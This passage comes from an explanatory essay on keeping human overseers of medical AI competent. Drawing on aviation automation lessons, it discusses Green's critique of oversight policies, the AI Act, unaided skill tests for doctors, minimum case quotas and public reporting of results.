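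Professional regulators already check on doctors. In Britain, doctors must renew their licence to practise every five years, mainly on the basis of annual appraisals. The appraiser could ask how a doctor has kept up her skill at tasks that a program now does for her. But an appraisal relies largely on what she reports and on records of her ordinary work. If she always uses the program, those records show only how well she does with it.

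### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who surveyed governments' oversight policies, argues that a policy people can't carry out can do harm. It makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and it shifts the blame from the agency that bought the system and the company that built it to the employee who failed to correct it.

Green would require an agency to show first that it is appropriate to use an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

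One reply is to create the conditions under which oversight works. Sterz and others hold that overseers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and work somewhere that rewards them for it. Drawing on this research, Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should oversee an AI if they benefit from approving it, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. A hospital that judges its oncologists by how many plans they sign each day would not meet these conditions, even if all the oncologists were excellent.

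This reply answers the claim that oversight can't work, but not the claim that a weak rule lends legitimacy to a bad system. An employer can satisfy a rule that requires only a competent person without creating any of these conditions.

The AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, use suitable data, and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a system that needs constant correction by its overseer shouldn't reach the market. This makes the Act less open to Green's criticism than a policy that merely puts an official in charge of an algorithm's output. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the remaining errors still needs evidence that they can.

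Aviation doesn't fully meet Green's standard either. Regulators certify a plane on the assumption that its crew has ordinary skills and has followed an appropriate training programme. The BEA found that there was no method for verifying whether a programme was appropriate. The Air France crew were legally qualified to oversee the automation, and under the rules, that counted as evidence that they could take over from it.

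### Testing people without AI

Regulators could require people who oversee AI to take regular tests without it. Twice a year, an oncologist might plan treatment for a set of old cases, and experts would score her plans. The two half-day sessions would take one of her roughly 220 working days and put no patient at risk. Her employer would pay for that time, as airlines generally do for simulator checks. A professional body could prepare the cases and split the cost among hospitals, since a small clinic couldn't afford to produce its own.

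The department that saves money by using the program shouldn't mark the test. The professional body could mark it, or experts from another hospital who don't know whose plans they are scoring. Someone would also have to supervise the test. The professional body would have to supply new cases each time, or doctors would learn them, as pilots learn the standard simulator failures. Some of the test should be unexpected. For example, the FAA suggests having pilots fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without their usual guidance displays or automatic thrust.

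A short test can't measure one person's skill precisely. Suppose, as before, that without AI a doctor in practice makes errors in 12% of cases and one out of practice makes errors in 30%. If each plans 20 cases of equal difficulty and the pass mark allows four errors, the doctor in practice has about an 8% chance of failing, and the doctor out of practice has about a 24% chance of passing. An employer could reasonably offer retraining after a failed test but shouldn't dismiss anyone over it.

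Results for a whole department are much clearer. In 200 cases, ten doctors who had kept practising would make about 24 errors and ten who had stopped would make about 60, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

### A minimum number of unaided cases

A rule could instead follow the three-landing requirement for pilots and make each doctor plan, say, ten cases without AI every 90 days. A doctor who fell short would have to plan several such cases under a colleague's supervision before approving the program's plans again. The employer would lose staff time, and if the cases were live, extra errors would harm some patients. Letting old cases count, as simulator landings do for pilots, would avoid that harm.

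This rule is easy to check, because the planning software can record whether the doctor opened the program's version. But the record doesn't show whether she planned the cases well. A doctor in a hurry could choose ten easy patients, or produce a careless plan and let a colleague repair it. Having someone else choose the cases at random, and add a few hard ones from the archive, could reduce cherry-picking.

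The number would also be a guess, so the FAA's objection to quotas applies. A regulator could set a low minimum to prevent complete disuse and revise it as test results came in. But hospitals might treat the minimum as proof that their doctors were in practice, as airlines could with the three-landing rule.

### Reporting the results

Hospitals could also be required to report how well their staff perform without AI, and how many planted errors staff catch when reviewing its work. Patients, insurers and regulators could then see whether a department's safeguard was working. If managers left before the loss of skill became visible, their successors would have a record of the decline.

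Hospitals would pay to collect the data, and the government would have to pay someone to check it. The cost of checking is easy to underestimate. BEA compared how often French authorities inspected airlines around the time of the accident. An airline with five long-haul planes might have one inspection for every 1,000 flights. Air France had 80 for 350,000 flights, or about one for every 4,000. Crews also knew what inspectors wanted to see and could behave accordingly. Inspectors had made no specific comments about Air France, although the airline's own safety review found that some of its long-haul pilots flew poorly.

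More reports don't necessarily help a regulator. Airlines sent the French authority so many incident reports, varying so widely in seriousness, that it had trouble telling which ones mattered. A health regulator would have the same trouble if every hospital sent it scores from a different test. If hospitals all used the same cases and scoring method, their scores would be comparable, and it would be harder for a hospital to set itself an easy test.

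Hospitals could still improve their figures without improving anyone's skill. A department could test only its best doctors, coach everyone just before the test, or move weak performers to other duties for the week. A regulator could counter some of this by choosing who is tested and when. Publishing each doctor's score would give staff more reason to cheat, and patients would learn little from it because individual scores are so noisy. Publishing the department's result and giving each doctor her own score in private would avoid both problems, although a doctor who did very badly would still have to stop approving plans until she had retrained.
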